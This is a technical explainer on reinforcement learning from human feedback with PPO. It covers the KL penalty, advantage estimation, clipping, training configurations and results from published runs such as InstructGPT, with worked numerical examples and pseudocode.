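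*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained, which limits the policy's opportunities to exploit the reward model's mistakes. It also discourages the policy from collapsing to a single kind of answer. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the second reason clearer:

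−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y|x) · log π_ref(y|x)

The first term, H(π), is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its answers are more varied. The second term is higher when the reference model assigns those answers a higher probability, which usually means they are fluent. In their experiments with style, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

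### The best possible policy

The objective has a known optimum:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

To get the optimal probability of an answer, take its probability under the reference model and multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an identity that proves the result. In the notation used here, it is

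E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side is the objective for one prompt. On the right, β · log Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the last term is zero only when the policy equals π*. Maximising the objective is therefore the same as bringing the policy closer to π*.

Z cancels when comparing two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Any constant that the reward model adds to all scores for a prompt cancels too, so it doesn't affect the optimum. In the earlier example about a presentation, answer A scored 1.5 and answer B scored 0.5. If the reference model finds them equally probable, the optimal policy divides its probability between the two as follows:

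| β | Factor in favour of A | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | almost 100% |

As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference model and the scores have less effect. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and the same β can allow much more drift with one reward model than with another.

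The formula also shows that the penalty may preserve little variety, because the optimal policy can give an answer a tiny probability, as the last row shows. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that this probability is never zero for an answer that has some probability under the reference model, and concludes that the optimal policy cannot collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that with a small β the optimal policy is itself nearly collapsed, so better optimisation would not prevent the problem. If two answers have equal scores and the reference model makes one of them 100 times more probable, the optimal policy keeps that ratio for every β, so lowering β doesn't help rare good answers either. They propose raising the reward of good answers that are improbable under the reference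 model, which gave more varied answers in their tests without lowering quality.

Nobody can train a chat model by computing π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes PPO as one approximate way to optimise the objective.

### Rewards for individual tokens

Because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum with one term per token. Software can therefore apply the penalty token by token, while the score arrives only at the last one:

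reward for token t = −β · log(π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)), plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose that answer A, with its score of 1.5, had only three tokens, and that β is 0.05:

| Token | Log-ratio | Policy's probability relative to the reference | Penalty term | Score | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.22 times | −0.01 | – | −0.01 |
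| 2 | 0.4 | 1.49 times | −0.02 | – | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.90 times | +0.005 | 1.5 | 1.505 |

The rewards add up to 1.475, which is the score minus 0.05 times the total log-ratio of 0.5. The third token gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. Such bonuses can't outweigh the penalties on average, because KL divergence is never negative.

A second answer scores 2.0, but its log-ratios add up to 20. Its total reward is 2.0 − 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, so training favours the first answer despite its lower score. A total of 20 means the policy makes the answer 485 million times more probable than the reference model does, but in an answer of 200 tokens this takes an average log-ratio of only 0.1, or about 10% more probability per token.

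Almost all of the reward comes at the end of the response, although earlier tokens may have determined whether the answer was good. PPO uses the critic to estimate how much each token contributed.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Common starting values for β are small. The documentation for Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, a widely used open-source tool, lists a default of 0.05. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on another such tool, uses 0.01 in its example for a 70-billion-parameter model.

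A fixed β doesn't fix how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

If the target is 8 and the measured divergence is 10, the error is 0.25, which the limit reduces to 0.2. β then rises by 2%, from 0.05 to 0.051. Letting the policy move further from the starting model increased its reward but made its text less natural.

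Developers can also change the reference model during training. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL, a method for long training runs that periodically resets the reference model. The paper contrasts ProRL with DAPO, one of several recent methods for verifiable rewards that drop the penalty.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Software can't compute the KL divergence between whole answers exactly, for the same reason that it can't compute Z, so it estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens. With ρ = π_ref(y_t) / π(y_t), the two most common estimators are

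k1 = −log ρ

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

k1 is the log-ratio from the example, so its values for the three tokens are 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1. The corresponding values of k3 are 0.019, 0.070 and 0.005. Averaged over enough samples from the current policy, both give the true divergence. k3 is never negative and usually fluctuates less, which made it look like the better choice.

The estimate can enter training in two places. InstructGPT and most PPO software subtract it from the reward, as in the example, and treat the result as a fixed number. GRPO instead adds the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and the software differentiates the estimate's formula directly.

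Putting the divergence estimate in the loss gives a different gradient from putting it in the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the gradient of the divergence generally has two parts. One comes from changes in the estimate for a given answer, and the other from changes in how often the policy gives that answer. An estimate in the loss captures only the first part, and an estimate in the reward captures only the second. For k1, the first part averages to zero because the reference model is frozen and the policy's probabilities must still add up to 1. k1 therefore gives the correct gradient in the reward and only noise in the loss.

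Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations by training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1:

| Estimator and place | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best test results |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
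| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, but with lower test results |

At β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward gave better results than putting k3 in the loss. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on other sciences for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model.

Liu, Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about k1 and explain why k3 works badly in the loss. If the policy makes an answer 100 times more probable than the reference model does, the pull back towards the reference should have a strength of log 100, or 4.6, but k3 gives 0.99. If the policy makes the answer 100 times less probable, k3 gives 99 instead of 4.6. The penalty is therefore too weak when the policy makes answers much more probable, and it can cause very large updates when the policy makes them much less probable. Liu and colleagues also prove that a third estimator, k2 = ½(log ρ)², gives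 the correct gradient when placed in the loss, as long as the answers come from the current policy.

PPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, so by the later updates the policy differs from the one that generated the answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that PPO automatically corrects for this when the penalty is in the reward, but software that puts the penalty in the loss usually omits the correction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, examine how each form of the penalty should be weighted in this case.

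The mathematical case for k1 in the reward is strong, but both teams' experiments used verifiable rewards and simpler algorithms than PPO. With an exact checker, there is no flawed reward model to guard against, and Shah and colleagues got better results with a smaller β. On a code-reasoning task, no penalty worked best. Their results help a developer choose an estimator, but not the value of β for RLHF.

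Hugging Face's PPO tool puts the penalty in the reward and uses k1 by default, which is a sound combination. It also offers k3, with the comment that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator". That comment refers only to how well k3 estimates the divergence. Selecting k3 in this tool puts it in the reward, and training with that combination collapsed in Shah and colleagues' runs.

### Common additions

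If an answer reaches the maximum length before the policy produces an end marker, the software cuts it off. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of such answers and uses 1.0 in its example commands. This penalty is off by default.

Developers can also add a length penalty, because people and reward models often favour longer answers. The policies in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model. A simple length penalty subtracts a small amount from the reward for each token beyond a limit. At 0.01 per token beyond 200, a 300-token answer loses 1.0. The developer has to set the limit carefully because some questions need long answers. The KL penalty already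 mildly discourages long answers, because it adds up over tokens.

InstructGPT's addition was to mix in pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The KL penalty offers limited protection against this, because it compares the policy with the reference model only on answers to the training prompts. The team therefore added a term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, and called the method PPO-ptx:

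maximise E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ · E_pretrain[log π(z)]

The first part is the usual objective, with the SFT model as the reference. In the second part, z is a passage from the pretraining data, and log π(z) is the quantity that pretraining maximises. The coefficient γ sets the weight of this second term, and setting it to zero gives ordinary PPO. The extra term greatly reduced the drops in performance on the standard tests without making labellers like the answers less. The paper uses the name InstructGPT for the models trained with it.

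## How PPO updates the model, step by step

PPO uses the penalised reward, which measures how good an answer is, to update the policy's parameters. In each round of training, the software uses a fresh batch of answers to make a few small updates to the policy and the critic, then discards the answers.

### Collecting answers and rewards

A round begins with a batch of prompts, usually a few hundred or a thousand. Ouyang and colleagues had about 31,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, all from users of OpenAI's API. Long runs go through their prompts several times. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work with open models. Each policy generated a million summaries of 116,722 Reddit posts, so each post was used eight or nine times.

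The policy samples its tokens at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. PPO depends on this variation because it learns from the differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

The software then records the reward model's score for each finished answer. For every token, it also records the log-probability under the policy and under the reference model, and the critic's prediction. These recorded values stay fixed for the rest of the round, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 4*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook. As the policy and critic change, the software needs to recompute only the policy's probabilities and the critic's predictions.

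The software uses these records to compute the token rewards, which were −0.01, −0.02 and 1.505 for answer A in the previous section. The last reward includes the score, which is easy to put in the wrong place in code. Answers differ in length, so the software pads the shorter ones to fill out the batch. The score should be added at the last real token. Lambert lists adding it at the end of the padded row among the bugs that let training run but teach the policy the wrong thing.

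### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the average reward of the policy's answers to a prompt x:

J = Σ_y π(y|x) · R(y)

R(y) is the total reward of answer y after the penalty. To raise J, the software needs its gradient, ∇J, which lists how much a small increase in each parameter would raise J. The software treats R(y) as a fixed number, so only the probabilities depend on the parameters:

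∇J = Σ_y R(y) · ∇π(y|x)

Nobody can compute this sum, because it runs over every possible answer. The derivation that Lambert sets out in *Lecture 3* gets round the problem with an identity from calculus, ∇π = π · ∇log π, which gives

∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) · R(y) · ∇log π(y|x) = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y|x)]

Each answer now counts in proportion to its probability, which is also how often it turns up when the policy generates answers. The software can therefore estimate the gradient by averaging R(y) · ∇log π(y|x) over the batch. Because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the estimate splits into one term per token:

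∇J = E[Σ_t R(y) · ∇log π(y_t)]

This expression is the policy gradient, where π(y_t) is the probability of token t given the prompt and the earlier tokens. ∇log π(y_t) is the direction to change the parameters to make that token more probable. The size of the reward determines how far to move them, and a negative reward reverses the direction. The method needs only the reward's value, so it works even when the reward can't be differentiated, as with a person's verdict or the result of a unit test.

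The effect is easiest to see at the policy's output layer, which gives every possible next token a number called a logit and converts the logits to probabilities. If the policy chose a token that had a probability of 0.30, the gradient of that token's log-probability is 0.70 with respect to its own logit. With respect to any other token's logit, the gradient is minus that other token's probability. A positive reward therefore raises the chosen token's logit and lowers all the others, with the largest decreases for the most probable tokens. If the chosen token already had a probability of 0.99, the gradient for its own logit is only 0.01, so tokens that were already almost certain have little effect on training.

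A token can't affect rewards that came before it, so the software can replace the total reward with the return, which is the sum of the rewards from that token on. This removes some noise from the gradient without changing its average. For answer A, the returns are 1.475, 1.485 and 1.505.

### Why a baseline lowers the noise

The policy gradient is correct on average, but an estimate from a limited number of answers can be far off. Take answers A and B, with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and ignore the penalty. Suppose that the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and that raising a single parameter, the log-odds of A against B, makes A more probable. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the software multiplies it by the reward of whichever answer it sampled:

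| Reward used | Update if the policy gave A | Update if the policy gave B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| The score plus 10 | 5.75 | −5.25 | 0.25 |
| The score minus 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first row, sampling B moves the parameter the wrong way. B is the worse answer, but its score is positive, so the update makes it more probable. The problem is worse in the second row, which could easily occur because a reward model's scores have no natural zero point. The average update is still correct, but it is now the small difference between two large numbers, so the software would need a great many samples to estimate it. Subtracting the average score, 1, makes the update correct whichever answer is sampled.

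The amount subtracted is called a baseline. It can't bias the gradient, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1:

E[b · ∇log π] = b · Σ ∇π = b · ∇(Σ π) = b · ∇1 = 0

The proof requires only that the baseline b does not depend on which token the policy chose. A good baseline depends on the prompt and the tokens so far, since some prompts are harder than others and some answers have already gone wrong. The baseline removes all the noise in this example, but only reduces it in real training, where there are far more than two possible answers.

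A natural baseline is the return the policy can expect from that point on. The difference between what a choice is worth and this expectation is called the advantage. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest noise possible. Nobody knows the true advantage, however, so PPO estimates it with the help of the critic. (GRPO instead compares several answers to the same prompt.)

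### The critic

The critic is a language model that outputs a single number, the value, at each position in an answer. V_t is the critic's prediction of the rewards still to come, given the prompt and the tokens before token t. In the running example, the critic predicts 1.0 before the first token, 1.1 before the second and 1.3 before the third.

Developers usually start the critic from the reward model's weights, as in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues kept their reward model small partly because training a full-size one was unstable, which they thought made it less suitable as a critic. The alternative, according to Lambert, is to start from the SFT model with a randomly initialised output layer. This uses fewer resources, but the critic's first predictions are meaningless and early training is unstable.

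Starting the critic from the reward model is better but still imperfect, because the reward model has learned to score an answer only at its last token. Huang and colleagues show that, on one summary, one of their reward models outputs −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 at the fifth and 0.65 at the last. A critic with the same weights begins with the same implausibly low values for unfinished answers. Training then teaches it to predict the final outcome from every position, so it comes to work like a reward model for single tokens. Some teams train the critic alone on answers that already have rewards before they begin to update the policy.

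### Estimating the advantages

The most direct estimate of a token's advantage is the return minus the value. For the first token of answer A, this is 1.475 − 1.0 = 0.475. This estimate is right on average even if the critic is bad, but it is noisy because the return also depends on every random choice the policy made later in the answer.

A second estimate looks only one token ahead, at how the critic's forecast changed:

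δ_t = r_t + γ · V_(t+1) − V_t

Here r_t is the token's reward. The discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less, but in RLHF it is normally 1. For the first token, δ is −0.01 + 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.09. Later token choices have little effect on this estimate, but its accuracy depends on how accurate the critic is.

Schulman and colleagues combined the two in generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which they developed for simulated robots learning to run and stand up:

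A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ_(t+2) + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later changes in the forecast receive. With λ = 0 only the token's own δ counts. With λ = 1 all the values in between cancel, and the result is the return minus the value. Because A_t = δ_t + γλ · A_(t+1), the software can start at the last token and work backwards. With λ = 0.95, and a value of zero after the last token because no more rewards can follow, the example gives:

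- token 3: 1.505 + 0 − 1.3 = 0.205
- token 2: (−0.02 + 1.3 − 1.1) + 0.95 × 0.205 = 0.18 + 0.195 = 0.375
- token 1: (−0.01 + 1.1 − 1.0) + 0.95 × 0.375 = 0.09 + 0.356 = 0.446

| Token | Reward | Value | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.090 | 0.446 | 0.475 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 1.1 | 0.180 | 0.375 | 0.385 |
| 3 | 1.505 | 1.3 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.205 |

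All three advantages are positive because the answer turned out better than the critic had predicted at each point. The first token has the largest advantage, even though the score came at the third, because the critic's prediction kept rising after the first token.

λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 give nearly the same result in a three-token answer, but not in a long one. With λ = 0.95, a surprise at the last token counts toward the estimate for a token 50 places earlier with a weight of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and for a token 200 places earlier with a weight of about 0.004%. The score therefore affects the early tokens of a long answer almost entirely through the critic, which has to learn to predict from the opening how well the answer will score. An accurate critic makes the estimates much less noisy without biasing them, but errors in the critic bias the estimates for the early tokens. Schulman and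 colleagues consider this bias more harmful than noise, because collecting more data reduces only the noise.

GAE also supplies the critic's training targets. The software adds each advantage to the value that the critic originally predicted, which gives 1.446, 1.475 and 1.505 for the three tokens, and then trains the critic to reduce its squared error:

critic loss = ½ · (V_t − target_t)²

Most PPO software limits how far the critic's values can move in one round. With a limit of 0.2, the first token's value starts at 1.0 and stops contributing to the update once it reaches 1.2, even though the target is 1.446. It can move further in the next round.

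Finally, the software usually whitens the advantages by subtracting their mean across the batch and dividing by their standard deviation, so that a batch with unusually high or low rewards doesn't cause an outsized update. Whitening can change an advantage's sign. If the average advantage in a batch were 0.3, the third token's 0.205 would become negative, and training would make that token less probable. When the critic is accurate, the average is already close to zero, so this rarely matters.

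### Reusing answers with a probability ratio

PPO then takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers, rather than one, because generating new answers is slow. According to OpenRLHF's documentation, generation takes 80% of training time.

After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, report that repeating the plain policy gradient on old data often changes the policy so much that it ruins it. Part of the solution is to weight each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy generated it:

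ρ_t = π(y_t) / π_old(y_t)

If a token's probability was 0.30 when the policy wrote the answer and is 0.33 now, the current policy would choose it 10% more often than the batch suggests. Its ratio is 1.1, so counting it 1.1 times makes up the difference. In general, averaging ρ_t · A_t over the old policy's choices gives the same result as averaging A_t over the current policy's choices:

Σ π_old · (π / π_old) · A = Σ π · A

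At the first step the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient of ρ_t · A_t is the ordinary policy gradient. In practice, this requires the same weights to always give the same probabilities. Huang and colleagues turn off dropout, a common training technique that disables random parts of a network, because it would move the ratios away from 1 before the policy had changed.

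The ratio corrects for the choice of one token, but not for the changed probability of the tokens before it, so it works well only while the two policies are close. Maximising ρ_t · A_t does not keep them close, because doubling the probability of a token with a positive advantage doubles its contribution to the objective.

### Clipping

PPO keeps the policies close by removing the incentive for large changes. It maximises the average, over all answer tokens, of

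min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t)

The clip function leaves a ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε unchanged and moves any other ratio to the nearer end of that range. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2, so a token whose probability started at 0.30 can rise to 0.36 or fall to 0.24 before clipping can take effect. The table uses the first token of answer A, whose advantage is 0.446 before whitening, and a token from a worse answer, whose advantage is −0.4. Both tokens had a probability of 0.30 when the policy generated them.

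| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.446 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.491 | Raises the token further |
| 0.446 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 0.580 | 0.535 | 0.535 | None |
| 0.446 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.312 | 0.357 | 0.312 | Raises the token |
| −0.4 | 0.27 | 0.9 | −0.360 | −0.360 | −0.360 | Lowers the token further |
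| −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.7 | −0.280 | −0.320 | −0.320 | None |
| −0.4 | 0.39 | 1.3 | −0.520 | −0.480 | −0.520 | Lowers the token |

In the second row, the good token's probability has already risen by more than 20%. The clipped term is the smaller one, and it stays at 0.535 however much the probability rises, so its gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to the update. The gradient is also zero in the fifth row, where a bad token's probability has already fallen by more than 20%.

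The third and sixth rows show why the formula takes the minimum instead of clipping every ratio. In these cases the token's probability has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates meant for other tokens. Clipping would remove the gradient that could bring it back. Taking the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so the gradient remains. For a bad token that has become much more probable, the gradient grows in proportion to the ratio.

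A token's probability can still move past the clipping limit, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters, and a single large step can take it well past the limit before clipping applies. Developers therefore monitor how often clipping happens. According to Lambert, clipping is doing nothing if it never happens, and the policy is changing too fast if it affects more than half the tokens. Hugging Face advises watching the average ratio, which should stay near 1. A value such as 2 or 0.1 means the updates are too drastic.

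In the original PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks, three times each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no limit on the updates, the average score was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random. With clipping, the average was 0.76 for ε = 0.1, 0.82 for ε = 0.2 and 0.70 for ε = 0.3. They also tried a KL penalty between the old and new policies, which reached 0.74 at best. These results strongly support limiting the updates in some way. They are much weaker evidence on whether 0.2 is the right limit for a language model with billions of parameters, although it remains a common setting.

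PPO's clipping and RLHF's KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but they compare it with different models. Clipping compares it with the policy from the start of the current round, which is updated with every batch. The penalty compares it with the reference model, which stays frozen for the whole run. Small changes in each round could still add up to a large change from the starting point, which only the penalty discourages.

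### The whole loop

In pseudocode, one round looks like this:

```
for each batch of prompts:
    answers = generate(policy, prompts)
    score   = reward_model(prompts, answers)     # one per answer
    old_lp  = log_probs(policy, answers)         # one per token
    ref_lp  = log_probs(reference, answers)
    value   = critic(prompts, answers)

    reward = -beta * (old_lp - ref_lp)
    reward[last token] += score

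    next_value = 0;  next_adv = 0
    for t from the last token back to the first:
        delta  = reward[t] + gamma * next_value - value[t]
        adv[t] = delta + gamma * lam * next_adv
        next_value = value[t];  next_adv = adv[t]
    target = adv + value
    adv    = whiten(adv)

    repeat K times, for each mini-batch of the answers:
        ratio = exp(log_probs(policy, answers) - old_lp)
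        policy_loss = -mean(min(ratio * adv,
                                clip(ratio, 1-eps, 1+eps) * adv))
        critic_loss = mean(0.5 * (critic(prompts, answers) - target)^2)
        take a gradient step on policy_loss + c * critic_loss
```

The policy loss has a minus sign because optimisers minimise. The pseudocode leaves out the limit on how far the critic can move and the masking that excludes prompts and padding from the loss. If the software takes only one step per batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping never applies, so PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient with GAE. Splitting the batch into mini-batches is enough to change this, because the update on the first mini-batch changes the policy before the second is used.

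Two correct implementations of PPO can train differently on the same data because they compute the mean in the loss differently. Lambert's example code averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. This gives every answer equal weight, so a token in a 20-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 200-token answer. OpenRLHF by default averages over all tokens at once, which gives longer answers more influence.

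### Three real configurations

The table compares the default settings of Hugging Face's TRL library, OpenRLHF's example command for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and a research run from August 2026. The research run is from *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), in which Glass, Tucker and colleagues used a modified version of verl, another open-source library, with prompts from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. They were testing whether certain edits to a model's weights survive further training, so they wanted an ordinary RLHF run rather than the highest possible score.

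| Setting | TRL defaults | OpenRLHF example | Glass and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | Left at the default | 0.2 |
| λ | 0.95 | Left at the default | 1.0 |
| Policy learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Critic learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers per batch | 8 per GPU | 1,024 | 256 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | – |
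| Maximum answer length | 53 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens |

The KL coefficients differ by a factor of 50, which is enough to change which answers training favours. In the previous section's example, with β = 0.05, training favoured answer A over an answer that scored higher but had drifted much further from the reference model. At β = 0.01, the rewards after the penalty would be 1.495 for answer A and 1.8 for the other answer. At β = 0.001, they would be 1.4995 and 1.98. Training would favour the other answer in both cases. The scale of the scores also matters, and it may differ between the three configurations. OpenRLHF's example normalises its rewards, for instance, and Glass and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

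The learning rate sets the size of each step. All three configurations use a version of the Adam optimiser, which changes a typical parameter by about the learning rate in each step. TRL's defaults take four steps per batch, each over the full batch, so a typical parameter changes by up to 12 × 10⁻⁶ in total. OpenRLHF's example goes over its 1,024 answers only once, in mini-batches of 128. That makes eight smaller steps and a total change of up to 4 × 10⁻⁶, a third of TRL's maximum.

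OpenRLHF's example sets the critic's learning rate 18 times as high as the policy's, and Glass and colleagues set theirs 10 times as high. This makes sense because the critic has to adjust as the policy changes, while a cautious developer wants the policy itself to change slowly. TRL uses one learning rate for both models. It also multiplies the critic's loss by 0.1, but this has less effect than it might seem to, because the policy and critic are separate models in TRL. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues call this coefficient irrelevant when the two share no parameters.

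With λ = 1.0, Glass and colleagues gave every token the full difference between the return and the critic's prediction. This makes the gradient correct on average even if the critic is poor, but noisier. With TRL's value of 0.95, the advantage estimates for the early tokens of a 256-token answer would depend almost entirely on the critic.

Lambert's typical ranges for RLHF are β from 0.01 to 0.1, two to six passes over each batch, a policy learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 256 to 1,024 prompts per batch. Lambert warns that these are not universal defaults, and each of the three configurations has at least one setting outside these ranges. The configurations also differ in their models, prompts and reward models, so comparing them can't show which settings are best.

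TRL's defaults need the most care, because people are most likely to use them unchanged. Most of them match the settings of Huang and colleagues, who were training models to summarise Reddit posts. The 53-token limit is the length of the longest human-written summary in their data, and it would cut off most chat answers after a few sentences. The batch size differs from theirs. Huang and colleagues used 512 answers per batch, while the default on a single GPU is 8, at the same learning rate. Gradients are much noisier in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, and Lambert considers larger batches one of the easiest ways to stabilise RLHF. Adjusting the learning rate can't fully make up for a small batch, because clipping ties the effective size of a step to the size of the batch. Hugging Face's benchmark command raises the batch to 64 answers per GPU.

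## What published training runs did and found

The evidence on whether RLHF produces a better chat model comes from developers who have published both their training method and their results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did this in 2022 and 2023. All three collected their own human comparisons and trained with PPO. Two runs from 2026, by StepFun and Amazon, kept the learned reward but changed other parts of the method.

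### InstructGPT (2022)

OpenAI took most of its prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could try early InstructGPT models that had only had supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues used at most 200 prompts from any one user. They also split the data by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. Each stage had its own prompts:

| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labellers added |
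|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | Customers and labellers | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,000 | Customers and labellers | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| PPO | 31,000 | Customers | Nothing |

The rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million preference pairs, depending on how many answers labellers ranked at a time. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one labeller judge each comparison. Chat made up 8.4% of the prompts, and requests for a piece of text, such as a story, made up 45.6%. More than 96% of the data was in English.

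The team trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all using a 6-billion-parameter reward model. For the largest policy, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. PPO with pretraining text mixed in took 60, and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Reinforcement learning used about 12 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% as much as pretraining.

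Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, with or without those examples. That famous result reflects supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF. A comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only had supervised fine-tuning better measures what the later stages added, and InstructGPT won that comparison 73.4% of the time.

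The test might have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written the prompts for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got much the same results. Labellers who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT by a similar margin.

Training data mattered a great deal. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, and the resulting models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the supervised baseline. Ouyang and colleagues note that these collections consist mostly of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

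InstructGPT also invented facts less often. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, it added other information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but no fewer without that instruction. When asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, which is unsurprising given that labellers put helpfulness first during training. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests for social bias.

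Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the instructions given to labellers. When it was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, its output was that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

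Mixing in pretraining text only partly repaired the losses on standard tests. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, had fallen but now rose above GPT-3's. The model still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and on two reading comprehension tests, DROP and a newer version of SQuAD. Strengthening the KL penalty instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. Measuring the policy's drift from GPT-3 rather than from the SFT model didn't help either.

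### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant (2022)

A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described a similar project at Anthropic. Anthropic trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. Training began with context distillation instead of fine-tuning on answers written by people. Context distillation trains a model to behave as though its prompt started with examples of a good assistant at work.

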